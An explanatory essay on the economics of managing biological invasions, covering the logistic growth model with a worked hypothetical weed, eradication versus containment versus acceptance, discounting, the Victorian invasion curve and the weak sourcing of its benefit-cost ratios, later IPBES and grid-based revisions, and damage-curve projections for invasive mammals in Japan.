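# The Invasion Curve and the Economics of Eradicating, Containing or Accepting an Invader

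## How an invasion grows and what a manager can do about it

A biological invasion starts when people carry a species, deliberately or by accident, into a region where it did not live before, and the species survives there, breeds and spreads. Only a fraction of introduced species do serious harm. Epanchin-Niell (2017), in *Economics of invasive species policy and management*, reserves the word "invasive" for these, which include the fungus that causes chestnut blight, the emerald ash borer (a beetle that attacks ash trees) and wild pigs. Even so, *Projecting future damage costs of non-native species* (Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of invasions at more than US$2 trillion.

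The economics of invasions grew out of the theory of renewable resources, which deals with how much of a valuable stock to harvest over time. In an invasion the stock is a pest, and the manager's aim, according to Olson's *The Economics of Terrestrial Invasive Species* (2006), is to minimize the combined cost of damage, prevention and control over all future years. Agencies often work from the invasion curve, a drawing that pairs the area an invader occupies with a recommended action. Calculating the least-cost policy takes more information than the curve provides. *Controlling Established Invaders* (Epanchin-Niell and Hastings, 2010) lists three inputs: how the invader spreads, what it costs to control, and the monetary value of its damage.

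### From arrival to saturation

Many arrivals fail, as when seeds land and die or a ship unloads insects into the wrong climate. Ecologists call a species established once it maintains a local population through its own breeding. In *The spread of non-native species*, Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish spread from movement, because a range grows only where the individuals that travel also survive and reproduce. In its simplest form, spread has a lag phase with little expansion, then a rapid phase, then saturation as the invader runs out of suitable habitat. They regard this model only as a useful heuristic.

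Some records fit the S-shaped curve quite well. *Mapping Gaps in Current Knowledge on the Biology and Ecology* counts the 10-by-10-kilometre squares that five newcomer fishes occupy in the Mediterranean. The counts for two of them, the bluespotted cornetfish and the silver-cheeked toadfish, follow the full curve and level off around 2020. Other invasions are more irregular. House sparrows advanced through Australia at 6 to more than 100 kilometres a year, compared with averages of 17 in the United States and 28 in Europe. A few long jumps can also start new colonies far ahead of the main front.

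The lag matters most to anyone who hopes to act early, and it turns out to be rarer than ecologists used to think. Much of the evidence comes from herbaria, collections of dried plants labelled with when and where they were picked. Two analyses of these records, from New Zealand and the American Midwest, found lags in 95% and 77% of cases. *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, by Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, reanalysed the same data and found lags in only 28% and 40%. The earlier analyses had fitted curves to running totals of specimens, in which one year's error carries over into every later year. Hyndman and colleagues modelled each year's count separately, relative to all the alien plants collected that year. They still warn against relying heavily on herbarium data, because few people were collecting when many of these plants first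 arrived.

*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) then applied the same rule for identifying a lag to more than 5,700 pairings of species and region. It found lags in 35% of them, averaging 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in the United Kingdom. Among species that had naturalized in several regions, 58% showed a lag in some and none in others, so a lag in one region is weak evidence of a lag in another. The causes are hard to determine. A plant may need time to adapt, or it may grow in a marginal climate until some of its seeds reach a better one. Robeck and colleagues favour the second explanation because 98% of the lagging species they could test occupied a different range of climates after the lag ended, though they acknowledge that patchy sampling could produce the same pattern.

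Lags look shorter for insects. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* cites a mean of 11.8 years across 35 non-native species. The lag of a particular pest is hard to forecast. For a tropical moth whose larvae feed on aubergine and related plants, the European Union's *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis* gives a central estimate of 34.5 years, with a 90% range of 4.8 to 92.2 years.

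### The logistic equation and an invented weed

The usual mathematical sketch of an S-shaped invasion is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the amount of the invader, which can be a number of animals, a density or, as in the example below, an area in hectares. The left-hand side, dN/dt, is the speed at which that amount changes with time t. The growth rate r is the pace at which the invader would multiply with unlimited room, and K, the carrying capacity, is the most that the environment can hold. While N is tiny next to K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K the term shrinks towards zero, and growth stops. Solving the equation gives the amount at any date from the starting amount N₀:

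N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Ahmed and colleagues used this equation to project the damage caused by five mammal species in Japan, partly because it is simple enough to fit to sparse data. They acknowledge that it holds K constant and ignores the problems specific to very small populations.

A hypothetical weed occupies 1 hectare at year 0, has a growth rate r of 0.35 a year, and has 10,000 hectares of suitable habitat. Each infested hectare loses $200 a year. Clearing the weed costs a fixed $200,000 plus $5,000 for each hectare it occupies. Future costs and losses are discounted at 5% a year. For simplicity, the example assumes that the weed spreads without a lag, every hectare is alike, and nobody brings in new seed.

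| Year | Area infested (hectares) | Share of suitable land | Damage per year at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | $200 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.3% | $6,600 |
| 15 | 187 | 1.9% | $37,400 |
| 20 | 988 | 9.9% | $198,000 |
| 25 | 3,869 | 38.7% | $774,000 |
| 30 | 7,841 | 78.4% | $1.57 million |
| 40 | 9,918 | 99.2% | $1.98 million |

The weed takes twenty years to fill the first tenth of its range and only ten more to cover most of the rest. It spreads fastest, at about 875 hectares a year, shortly after year 26, when it holds half the suitable land.

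The weed had been doubling about every two years from the start, though someone who came across 33 hectares after ten years might describe the decade as a lag. Some ecologists call this slow-looking start of exponential growth an "inherent" lag, which *Population growth lags in introduced species* distinguishes from a prolonged lag, in which a species persists at low numbers for a long time. Hyndman and colleagues reject the idea that exponential growth has any built-in lag. The distinction matters in practice because a few years of careful measurement would reveal the weed's growth rate, and so its future spread, whereas measurements taken during a true lag would badly understate the later growth rate.

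### Eradication, containment and acceptance

Eradication means removing every individual of an invader from a defined area. Most of the money is spent at the beginning, and removing the last individuals is expensive. Olson cites historical campaigns in which the final 1 to 10 percent of an invasion may have cost as much to remove as the first 90 to 99 percent. The weed's flat $200,000 is a crude estimate of the cost of finding and removing the last plants, and at year 10 it makes up more than half of the $365,000 bill. Surveys have to continue after the last detectable plant is gone, until the manager is reasonably sure that none remain. Epanchin-Niell describes the decision to stop as a trade-off between the cost of more searching and the cost of stopping too early and having the invasion return.

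Containment means stopping an established invader from spreading past a chosen boundary. Its costs recur for as long as the boundary is to hold, and the invader keeps causing financial losses behind it every year. The cost depends heavily on the boundary's length, so a coastline or mountain range that closes off part of it saves money every year. Managers have used barrier zones against insects including the gypsy moth, the screwworm and the boll weevil. Some of these zones aim only to slow the spread. Epanchin-Niell considers this worthwhile in itself, since delay keeps land productive for longer and leaves time for better control methods to appear.

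Acceptance means giving up control except at particular valuable sites. It needs little or no control budget, but the damage continues indefinitely. For the weed, that damage would level off at about $2 million a year. A manager who accepts an invader may still have reason to track it. Communities in the path of the emerald ash borer, for instance, can treat their ash trees in time if surveys show that the beetle is close.

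### Comparing costs that fall in different years

Eradication requires heavy spending soon, while accepting the invader leads to heavy losses later, so a manager needs a way to compare money across years. Discounting does this by reducing a future sum for each year of delay, because a dollar kept today could earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 of damage ten years away counts as $100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $61 now. Adding up the discounted damage from every future year gives its total present value. If the damage is the same every year and never ends, the present value is the yearly damage divided by the discount rate. For one hectare that stays infested with the weed forever, with no further spread, $200 of damage a year therefore has a present value of $200 ÷ 0.05 = $4,000.

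The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of damage avoided divided by the present value of money spent. Clearing that one hectare costs $5,000 before the flat charge, so the ratio is $4,000 ÷ $5,000 = 0.8. A project with a ratio below 1 loses money. But the ratio depends on the discount rate, and at 2% the same damage would be worth $10,000 and the ratio would be 2.

At a 5% discount rate, the damage the weed does on land it already occupies never justifies clearing it, so the case for removal depends on its spread. Olson explains that the value of removing one unit of an invader is the discounted sum of all the future damage that unit and its descendants would have caused. Left alone, the weed's first hectare becomes 988 hectares by year 20. The weed does $198,000 of damage in that year alone, which has a present value of about $74,500, more than a third of the $205,000 that removal would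 have cost at the outset. Adding up the damage from every year and choosing the best time to act requires an optimal-control model, which finds the course of action with the lowest total cost over time.

Epanchin-Niell gives two cautions about the benefit-cost ratio. An analyst who can price only some of a project's benefits may still be able to show that they exceed its costs, but cannot show that the project isn't worthwhile, because the ratio counts every omitted benefit as zero. The ratio is also better suited to choosing among separate, predefined projects, whereas most managers have to decide how much to spend on control, and the effects of control in one place depend on what happens in neighboring areas.

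### Very small populations and repeat arrivals

Under the logistic equation, even one hectare of weed grows at nearly its maximum proportional rate. Real populations sometimes do worse when they are sparse, usually because individuals cannot find mates or lose the protection of numbers. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Allee. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, distinguishes strong from weak forms. A strong Allee effect makes a population shrink when it is below a threshold, while a weak one slows growth at low numbers without stopping it.

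*Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* works out the threshold for common ragweed. In its model the share of surviving plants that manage to reproduce falls as the stand thins, which gives

threshold = θ / ((1 − P)[(1 − P)λ − 1])

where λ is the number of offspring per plant, P is the share of plants that die before fruiting, and θ is the strength of the Allee effect. Take invented values of λ = 3, P = 0.5 and θ = 10. The threshold is 40 plants per plot: a stand of 50 grows to about 54 the next year, while a stand of 30 drops to 27 and keeps falling. Killing more plants also moves the threshold itself. If control raises P to 0.6, the threshold climbs to 125, and stands that would have recovered now die out.

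An Allee effect could spare managers what is often the most expensive part of an eradication, the search for the last few individuals. *Can a Mate-Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* raises the possibility that a population pushed below its threshold might go extinct without further intervention. It would be rash to count on this without evidence for the species in question. *From trickle to flood*, for example, concludes that tropical fruit flies in California can persist at extremely low, hidden numbers.

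Reintroduction weakens the case for eradication, because if the species keeps arriving, each success lasts only until the next arrival. Suppose the weed has a 5% chance of returning in any year, and the manager always finds it at 1 hectare and removes it for $205,000. The expected cost of repeat removals is $10,250 a year, which at a 5% discount rate has a present value of $10,250 ÷ 0.05 = $205,000. Staying free of the weed therefore costs twice as much as the first removal alone, and slower detection would raise the cost further. Epanchin-Niell finds eradication most likely to be the best policy when the invasion is small at detection and reintroduction is improbable or infrequent.

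Repeat arrivals can also carry an invader past a threshold that a single small group would never have crossed, and they make boundaries harder to hold. Haubrock and colleagues point out that quarantines may fail when new colonists come from outside the area under surveillance. Storms can also spread invaders past boundaries. In 1938 a hurricane blew gypsy moths across the barrier zone along the Hudson River. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 helped to spread citrus canker, a disease of citrus trees, so widely in Florida that the US Department of Agriculture abandoned an eradication programme begun in 1996.

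## What the invasion curve shows and where it came from

Several agencies in Australia and the United States use an invasion curve taken from the *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), the Victorian Government's plan for managing weeds and pest animals in that Australian state. The curve plots the area an invader occupies against time, with no units on either axis. It is S-shaped, beginning when the species enters the state and levelling off when it fills its potential range. The diagram divides the curve into four stages and gives each one an action and a figure for "economic returns". A figure of 1:25 means $25 of benefit for every dollar spent, or a benefit-cost ratio of 25.

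| Stage | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Species absent | Prevention | 1:100 |
| A few localised populations | Eradication | 1:25 |
| Many populations, increasing rapidly | Containment | 1:5–10 |
| Widespread and abundant | Asset-based protection | 1:1–5 |

Asset-based protection is the framework's version of acceptance. The government still protects valuable sites, where it manages the invader alongside other threats such as salinity and erosion. A 1:1 return, the bottom of the range, means the work only breaks even. The Victorian Government's definition of containment includes eradicating small satellite infestations as well as holding the boundary of the main one.

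The text is more cautious than the diagram. The Victorian Government says eradication could be almost as cost-effective as prevention, although the diagram shows prevention with four times the return. It expects containment to be worthwhile for only a few high-risk species, although every spreading invader on the diagram passes through a containment stage. It also cites Panetta and Timmins (2004) for the observation that a weed can almost never be eradicated once the infestation exceeds 1,000 hectares.

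The example weed passes that size just after year 20, when it occupies 1,000 of its 10,000 suitable hectares and is still near the bottom of the S-curve. In a district with only 2,000 suitable hectares, an infestation of the same size would be halfway up the curve. The diagram's axes have no units, so it cannot show where eradication stops being realistic.

### Where the four ratios came from

The Victorian Government justifies its ranking by saying that "analyses of biosecurity programs generally show" prevention to be the most cost-effective action, with returns falling as an invasion progresses. It does not name these analyses there, and it gives no reference for the four ratios. The closest thing to a source is an economic model of weeds in the Australian grains industry by Jayasuriya, Jones and van de Ven (2008). In that model, the largest benefits come from acting against highly invasive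 weeds while their populations are small. This supports the direction of the ranking for weeds in one industry, but it does not explain why prevention should return 100 and eradication 25.

The government makes one exception to the ranking, for biological control, the release of a natural enemy of the pest, such as an insect that feeds on a weed. An assessment of Australia's biological control of weeds since 1903 put the return at about $23 per dollar. Managers usually apply the method to species that are already widespread, for which the diagram gives a return of at most $5 per dollar. It suits only some species, but a manager who chose actions purely by stage could overlook an option that returns almost as much as the diagram's figure for eradication.

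The ranking is older than the diagram. The Parliament of Australia's *Cost of responding to invasive species* (2004), a committee's summary of the evidence it had received, quotes a 2002 report on Queensland by the consultancy AEC Group. That report ranked prevention ahead of eradication, and eradication ahead of containment. AEC Group also produced the $23 estimate for biological control, so Victorian officials probably knew its work.

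A possible precursor of the 1:25 ratio appears in the same evidence, where the Queensland Government cited a 2001 analysis projecting a 25:1 return from eradicating the red imported fire ant, though the match may well be a coincidence. The committee also heard an estimate of 7.9 for eradicating branched broomrape, a parasitic weed, but that figure would fall in Victoria's range for containment. The 1:100 ratio for prevention has no such obvious precursor.

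In *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions*, Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) attribute the ratios to "hypothetical supposition" that follows the principle that prevention is better than cure. Their references support the principle but do not record how the Victorian department chose its numbers. Without such a record, it is safest to read the ratios as a judgement about order and rough size.

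Even the ranking of options depends on which benefits an analyst counts. The Parliament of Australia printed a table comparing what $1 million would achieve in various conservation programmes. Eradicating new outbreaks of potentially weedy plants would secure 83 native species, while limiting the spread of *Phytophthora*, a group of microbes that kill plants, would secure 35. The table also gives each programme a benefit-cost ratio for its "collateral" benefits, which is 40 for limiting *Phytophthora* and only 1.4 for eradicating the weeds.

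### Earlier curves and later copies

Egawa and colleagues trace the invasion curve to a 1995 paper by the ecologists Hobbs and Humphries on managing plant invasions. The 1995 curve plotted the invader's abundance on its vertical axis. According to Egawa and colleagues, economic returns first appeared on the curve in 2010, in the Victorian version. Advice tied to the stages of invasion was circulating in the United States well before then. *Plant Invasions*, a US Fish and Wildlife Service training page archived in 2008, cites Hobbs and Humphries and recommends containing a population during its colonization phase, when eradication is already very difficult. Once the plant is widespread, it suggests restoring small areas of high value.

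Victoria soon qualified the four ratios. *A heuristic framework for invasive species research planning and measurement* (Harris, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) reproduces Version 2.0 of the diagram, dated July 2013, in which the words "indicative only" follow the heading for economic returns. The ratios continued to spread, and the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, a local plan, still prints all four with the same caveat.

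American versions put more weight on the cost and difficulty of control. *The Invasion Curve* (Harvey and Mazzotti, 2014) adapted the Victorian diagram for the public in South Florida. It explains that eradication becomes less likely and control more expensive as a species spreads, but it gives no ratios. It also places local examples on the curve. The puff adder, a venomous African snake sold as a pet, illustrates prevention because it had not established itself in Florida. The Argentine tegu, a large lizard that was expanding into new areas, illustrates containment, and the Burmese python illustrates long-term management.

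The US Fish and Wildlife Service also distributes an adaptation of the Victorian curve. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, gives much the same description in its glossary as Harvey and Mazzotti.

In 2020 the South Florida Ecosystem Restoration Task Force added control costs to the vertical axis, alongside the affected area. The addition is useful to managers, but one line can represent both quantities only if they rise together, and often they do not. The example weed's area grows 33-fold between year 0 and year 10, while the cost of clearing it rises by less than 80%, from $205,000 to $365,000, because most of the early cost is the fixed charge. Someone who read the cost from the area curve would greatly overestimate how much a ten-year wait adds to the cost. For other invaders,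 cost could rise faster than area, for instance if they become harder to remove without spreading further.

### What a manager cannot read from the curve

The printed ratios are averages, but a manager with money left to spend needs to know the return on the next dollar. Suppose an agency spends $3 million on border inspections. The first million avoids $280 million of damage, the second $17 million and the third $3 million. The average return is 100:1, as on the Victorian diagram. A fourth million would probably avoid less than $3 million of damage, so the agency would do better to spend it on a containment programme where the next million avoids $8 million. For this kind of reason, Kompas, Chu and colleagues, in *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures*, divide a budget across threats and measures to get the highest overall return, instead of following the common practice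 of ranking projects by their benefit-cost ratios.

Ratios can also mislead when a manager must choose between two programmes. If one costs $1 million and avoids $25 million of damage, while the other costs $10 million and avoids $60 million, the first has the better ratio, 25 against 6, but the second leaves the public $50 million better off after costs, against $24 million. *Biosecurity Economics* examines this conflict in the choice between eradication and containment, and relates it to how fast the invader spreads, how much damage it does and how long it goes undetected.

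It is also unclear which programmes belong in the average. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, point out that scientists rarely publish failed control efforts and that few evaluations compare a programme with doing nothing. An average of published programmes is therefore probably too high, and there is little reason to expect the error to be the same at every stage.

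Invasions progress at different speeds, so the curve's horizontal axis, time since arrival, can mislead people into treating a recent arrival as an early-stage invasion. In September 1998 divers surveyed the harbour and marinas at Darwin, in northern Australia, and found no black-striped mussels. The Parliament of Australia records that by the following March the mussels had reached densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. By contrast, Haubrock and colleagues report that *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, an alga from the north-west Pacific, lived in a French lagoon for 13 years after its introduction in 2002 without visible harm or spread.

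Even when a species follows the logistic equation exactly, the time since it arrived is a poor guide to how far it has spread unless its growth rate is also known. The example weed reaches 1,000 hectares just after year 20, but a weed growing at half the rate would need 40 years. The Darwin mussels could be removed because they were confined to three enclosed marinas, which the authorities could quarantine and dose with chemicals. The authorities did this within weeks of the discovery, but the small area mattered more to their success than the date the mussels arrived.

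On the curve, damage appears to grow in proportion to the area occupied. This holds for the example weed only because it costs $200 a year on every infested hectare. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, note that economic analyses often assume such a straight-line relationship between a pest's density and its damage without checking. Damage may level off early, or may not appear until the pest passes a threshold. They find no simple relationship between the number of wild dogs in Australia and the cost of the livestock the dogs kill.

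Trade restrictions can make harm depend even less on the area invaded. The Victorian Government gives the example of branched broomrape, whose presence alone may prevent farmers from selling produce in some markets. A few infested paddocks could cost an industry nearly as much as many would. The curve would show a small invasion with ordinary returns from eradication, even though annual damage could already be close to its maximum.

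Containment, the middle stage of the curve, may not be an option for a manager who has missed the chance to eradicate a species. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* concludes that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. Harris and colleagues explain that the two can cost similar amounts because stopping all further spread may require much the same work as removing the species. They add that what agencies call containment may in practice only suppress an invader.

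The last stage, protecting selected sites, has a similar weakness. It works best against a species with a well-defined range and a slow-moving front. Fleming and colleagues argue that it suits wild dogs and plants with wind-blown seed poorly, because these range or disperse well beyond any single protected site. They suggest that reducing the whole regional population first, and then containing it at a low density, might bring a better return than protecting sites indefinitely. The curve runs in one direction, so it doesn't include this option. But the proposal rests on a hypothetical graph, and they call for further investigation. It also depends on persuading enough landholders to take part.

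### Two revisions from 2026

IPBES published a redesigned curve in its 2023 assessment of invasive species. Egawa and colleagues, who helped develop it, explained the reasoning behind it in their 2026 paper. Their main criticism of the older curve is that it was based on experience with plants on land, where people can usually find the edges of an invasion. In the sea and in connected rivers, larvae and spores can drift unseen, and people often discover a species only after it has spread widely. The IPBES framework therefore has two panels, one for land and closed waters and one for marine and connected waters.

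In the framework, managers on land and in closed waters first concentrate on the routes by which species arrive and on removing particular species. As the invasion advances, they shift to protecting particular sites and ecosystems, which includes restoring native vegetation after they remove the invader. In marine and connected waters, few options remain once a species has arrived. Egawa and colleagues consider eradication there effective only for species that move little and live in enclosed or small areas, like the Darwin mussels. Efforts against invasive mussels in North American lakes failed, probably because managers could not treat the whole connected system and mussels returned from the untreated parts.

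The framework also adds preparedness, which means having removal tools, watch lists and response plans ready before a species arrives. On its graph, a solid line shows the invasion without management, and new dashed lines show the expected course if managers act at each stage. This improves the graph because the benefit of a programme is the difference between these two courses. But the lines still have no units, so a manager cannot measure that difference from the graph.

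IPBES left out the economic returns because, as Egawa and colleagues explain, the strategies are too different for a general comparison. Prevention has to cover many more species than eradication does, including some that would never have arrived, and the strategies spread their costs over very different lengths of time. This is a good argument against printing four ratios, but it is harder to reconcile with Egawa and colleagues' conclusion that prevention and preparedness are "clearly" the most cost-effective options. They reach that conclusion by including social, cultural and environmental benefits, which makes it broader but harder to test.

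The IPBES framework also treats the lag phase as a crucial window for eradication. Robeck and colleagues found no lag in most of the plant invasions they studied, so managers should not count on one.

Haubrock and colleagues move further from the S-shaped line. They replace time with a grid of two dimensions, how far a population has spread and how much harm it does. An established population can occupy any of four states:

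| Spread | Harm | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Little visible | Monitor, or eradicate as a precaution |
| Limited | Visible | Eradicate while feasible and reduce the damage |
| Visible | Little visible | Contain before harm develops |
| Visible | Visible | Contain or control, and protect valuable areas |

The grid separates invasions that the Victorian curve would group together. For a species that has spread widely but does little visible harm, the curve would call for only asset protection, and perhaps no action if nobody could name a damaged asset. Haubrock and colleagues recommend acting anyway, since the species may grow denser or reach more sensitive places. They also allow populations to move between states in either direction as the climate changes, natural enemies appear or people carry the species somewhere new.

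Their example of such a move is the alga, which arrived at the Strait of Gibraltar in 2015 after its quiet years in the French lagoon, spread rapidly and smothered reefs. This is good evidence that a species harmless in one place can be very harmful in another, but weaker evidence that a quiet population will turn harmful where it is, because the damage followed a second introduction at a different site.

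Haubrock and colleagues set no threshold for "visible" spread or harm in their grid, and they acknowledge that managers usually lack the information to assess either. A poorly monitored population could therefore be placed in the "little visible harm" row only because nobody had looked. The grid also leaves out costs, so managers can use it to identify options but not to judge whether they are worth paying for. For that, Haubrock and colleagues want managers to set a measurable target, such as keeping a pest below a given density for a given number of years within an annual budget, and to compare ways of meeting it.

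### Why agencies keep a simple curve

The original diagram takes seconds to understand, and its shape is roughly right for many land plants. Egawa and colleagues criticize it, but they credit it with helping decision-makers see what can happen if they let an invader establish and spread.

The invasion curve may be most useful for justifying early spending. Harvey and Mazzotti observe that the public typically becomes aware of an invasive species at the containment stage, after the best chance of eradication has passed. The curve's long, low section before the steep rise gives officials a way to argue for spending on a species that few voters have noticed. A two-dimensional grid or a pair of panels would make that point less quickly.

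Harris and colleagues also used the curve to plan research for Tasmania's biosecurity agency, which was moving on from a large programme against foxes. They sorted research projects by the stage of the curve each would help with, and added a fifth group for questions that affect every stage, such as how to involve the public. This let them measure how evenly research effort was spread, and made them less likely to choose projects just because existing staff had the right skills. The sorting required reasonably distinct stages but didn't use the ratios.

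The diagram can serve these purposes without the four ratios, which are its least supported part. Some officials may want to keep the ratios because numbers are persuasive in a budget meeting, but they are persuasive because listeners assume that somebody calculated them, and a label reading "indicative only" does not correct that assumption. The Victorian Government requires a risk assessment, a feasibility study and a cost–benefit analysis of each species before it makes a substantial investment in statewide containment, so it does not treat its own 1:5–10 ratio as sufficient grounds for spending money.

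## Estimating spread, damage and the cost of delay

The cost–benefit analysis that Victoria requires is only as good as its estimates of spread, damage and removal cost. Managers usually need these estimates early, when there is little to measure.

### Spread

Because early growth is almost exponential, two surveys are enough to estimate the growth rate:

r = ln(N₂/N₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the areas found in years t₁ and t₂, and ln is the natural logarithm. The example weed covers 33 hectares in year 10 and 94 in year 13, which gives the correct rate of 0.35, and its true area in year 25 is 3,869 hectares. If surveyors missed a fifth of the infested area in the first survey and none in the second, they would estimate a rate of 0.42 and forecast about 6,000 hectares in year 25. If they missed a fifth in the second survey instead, they would estimate 0.27 and forecast about 1,700. Further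 surveys would narrow this range, but the weed would keep spreading in the meantime.

Early surveys also contain almost no information about the carrying capacity, because the weed would cover 33 hectares in year 10 whether it had 10,000 suitable hectares or only 2,000. Analysts have to estimate the carrying capacity from other evidence, for instance by mapping land that resembles the places where the species already grows.

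Many invaders have never been surveyed. In a 2026 study of Japanese mammals, Ahmed and colleagues addressed this by estimating population growth from records of damage. This only works if the analyst knows how damage depends on the number of invaders, which is often the least certain of the three inputs.

### Four shapes of damage

*Managing the impact of invasive species* (Yokomizo, Possingham and colleagues, 2009) compares the straight-line relationship between density and damage with three alternatives. A low-threshold species does most of its damage while still rare. Wild radish is one because, like branched broomrape, it can trigger trade restrictions even in small amounts. A high-threshold species does little harm until it is abundant. The paper's example is Paterson's curse, a weed that is toxic to livestock, though they avoid it when it is sparse. The third alternative, an S-shaped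 curve, falls between these two, with damage rising fastest at medium densities.

One formula gives all three curves:

D(z) = M × a × [1/(1 + e^(−10(z − s))) − b]

D is the yearly damage, M is its maximum, and z is the invader's density as a share of carrying capacity. The parameter s sets where damage climbs most steeply. A value of 0 gives the low-threshold curve, 0.5 the S-shaped one and 1 the high-threshold one. The constants a and b are set so that damage is zero when the invader is absent and M when it is at capacity. Yokomizo and colleagues wrote the formula for density but note that it can also be used for area. The table applies the formula to the example weed, with M at $2 million a year in every row.

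| Damage curve | Year 10 (33 ha) | Year 20 (988 ha) | Year 30 (7,841 ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-threshold | $33,000 | $915,000 | $2.0 million |
| Straight line | $6,600 | $198,000 | $1.6 million |
| S-shaped | $450 | $22,500 | $1.9 million |
| High-threshold | $6 | $300 | $414,000 |

In year 20 the estimates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although the weed, its area and its eventual damage are the same in every row.

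Yokomizo and colleagues modelled a pest with one generation a year to measure the cost of misjudging how damage rises with pest density. Each year a manager chooses how much effort to put into killing the pest, and the survivors breed. They calculated the effort that minimizes the combined cost of damage and control, over five years in the main runs. They then had the manager assume that damage rises in a straight line with density when the true curve had a different shape, and measured the extra cost.

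The manager did too little against low-threshold species. This mistake caused the greatest loss when the pest was rare, because a large effort could have eradicated it then. Against high-threshold species, the manager did too much, spending money every year to prevent very little damage. In both cases, the loss grew with the pest's maximum damage. Mistaking an S-shaped curve for a straight line usually caused little loss. These results are in the model's own units, so they can be used to rank the errors but not to estimate their cost in money.

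In the model, the best policy against a low-threshold species was to do nothing if its maximum damage was small compared with the cost of control, because modest control of such a pest hardly reduces the damage when it is abundant. For the same reason, a small fixed annual budget achieved almost nothing against a low-threshold species, though it reduced the damage from other species efficiently.

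Studies disagree about how to manage high-threshold species. Yokomizo and colleagues see little benefit in eradicating them and suggest controlling them when they become dense. Ahmed and colleagues recommend acting before the threshold, because such species seem harmless until their costs surge.

The disagreement seems to be mainly about the cost of late control. In the 2009 model, a given amount of effort kills the same share of the pest whether there are ten individuals or a thousand, so a manager loses little by waiting. That assumption is reasonable for spraying a single field, which needs full treatment either way, but poor for a weed spreading across a district. The example weed would cost $5.1 million to clear in year 20 and $39.4 million in year 30. If its damage followed the high-threshold curve, a manager seeing losses of $300 a year would have no warning of that increase.

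### Five mammals in Japan

The 2026 study covers Pallas' squirrel, the small Indian mongoose, the nutria (a large South American rodent), the masked palm civet and the raccoon. Ahmed and colleagues took yearly damage figures for each species from InvaCost, a database of published invasion costs, and added them into a running total starting in 2000 or 2001. They assumed that the population grew logistically and that the total damage to date depended on its density through one of five curves, the three above and two intermediate ones. For each curve they found the growth rate, starting density and eventual total that best matched the records. They then used the best-fitting curve to project the total damage to 2050.

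Only two of the five curves were the best fit for any species. The high-threshold curve best fitted the squirrel, mongoose and civet. The nutria and raccoon best fitted what the study calls a high-density curve (s = 0.75), on which damage starts to climb somewhat earlier and slows as the population nears capacity.

| Species | Total damage by last record | Projected total by 2050 | Upper confidence limit | Years from first record to surge |
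|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Indian mongoose | $0.24m | $0.29m | $0.43m | 78 |
| Pallas' squirrel | $1.00m | $1.17m | $1.27m | 70 |
| Nutria | $18.5m | $21.3m | $22.0m | 62 |
| Raccoon | $45.2m | $57.2m | $60.1m | 44 |
| Masked palm civet | $56.8m | $83.2m | $88.0m | 62 |

The study's central projections range from $0.29 million to $83 million. The range in its abstract, $0.43 million to $88 million, comes from the upper confidence limits. The study estimates that costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after each species was first recorded. For four of the five species, costs then took 14 to 20 years to reach 90% of their eventual total. Mongoose costs took 35 years, but that estimate rests on only nine years of data.

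Ahmed and colleagues warn that the projections are maximum estimates, because they assume management continues as it has in the past. If rising damage prompts a stronger response, the real costs will be lower. This has partly happened already for the mongoose. A trapping programme that began in 2000 removed it from the island of Amami-Oshima, which the authorities declared mongoose-free in 2024.

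The projections could also be far too low. The model assumes that total damage levels off as the population does, so a stable population eventually does almost no further damage each year. The example weed, by contrast, costs about $2 million every year once it has filled its range. The civet did $56.8 million of damage over the 18 years of records, or about $3.2 million a year, but its projected total for 2050 allows only $0.8 million a year after that. If damage continued at its past average, the 2050 total would be about $161 million, nearly twice the "maximum". Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to an invader, but acknowledge that a fixed ceiling may not hold where a species is still expanding into new areas.

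The timing of the surge is also doubtful. A running total that starts in 2000 is close to zero that year, however much damage the animals had already done. For every species except the mongoose, the estimated surge starts between 2001 and 2006, just after the records begin. Ahmed and colleagues accept that delays in noticing and reporting damage could explain part of the pattern. They also left out unreported early costs, though they expect these to be small.

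A test in the same study adds to this doubt. To demonstrate the method, Ahmed and colleagues drew ten yearly costs at random between zero and $1 million, so the costs had no underlying trend. The model still fitted the running total closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). It placed the start of a surge at about year 3 and projected a ceiling of $11.3 million, though costs continuing at the same average would pass that total in about 27 years. This suggests that a close fit to a running total is a poor guide to whether costs will level off, much as Hyndman and colleagues found when they reanalysed running totals of plant specimens. It is weaker evidence for Ahmed and colleagues' own conclusion, that the model can work from a few early records.

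All the Japanese damage records come from one publication, so they are consistent with each other. But a quirk in how its compilers counted damage would affect the figures for all five species.

### What removal costs

The last individuals are expensive to remove because somebody has to find them. Suppose 1,000 plants are scattered over a valley, and each search of the valley costs $10,000 and finds half of the plants still there. The first search removes 500 plants, at $20 each. Before the tenth search, only about two plants remain, and that search is likely to find one for $10,000.

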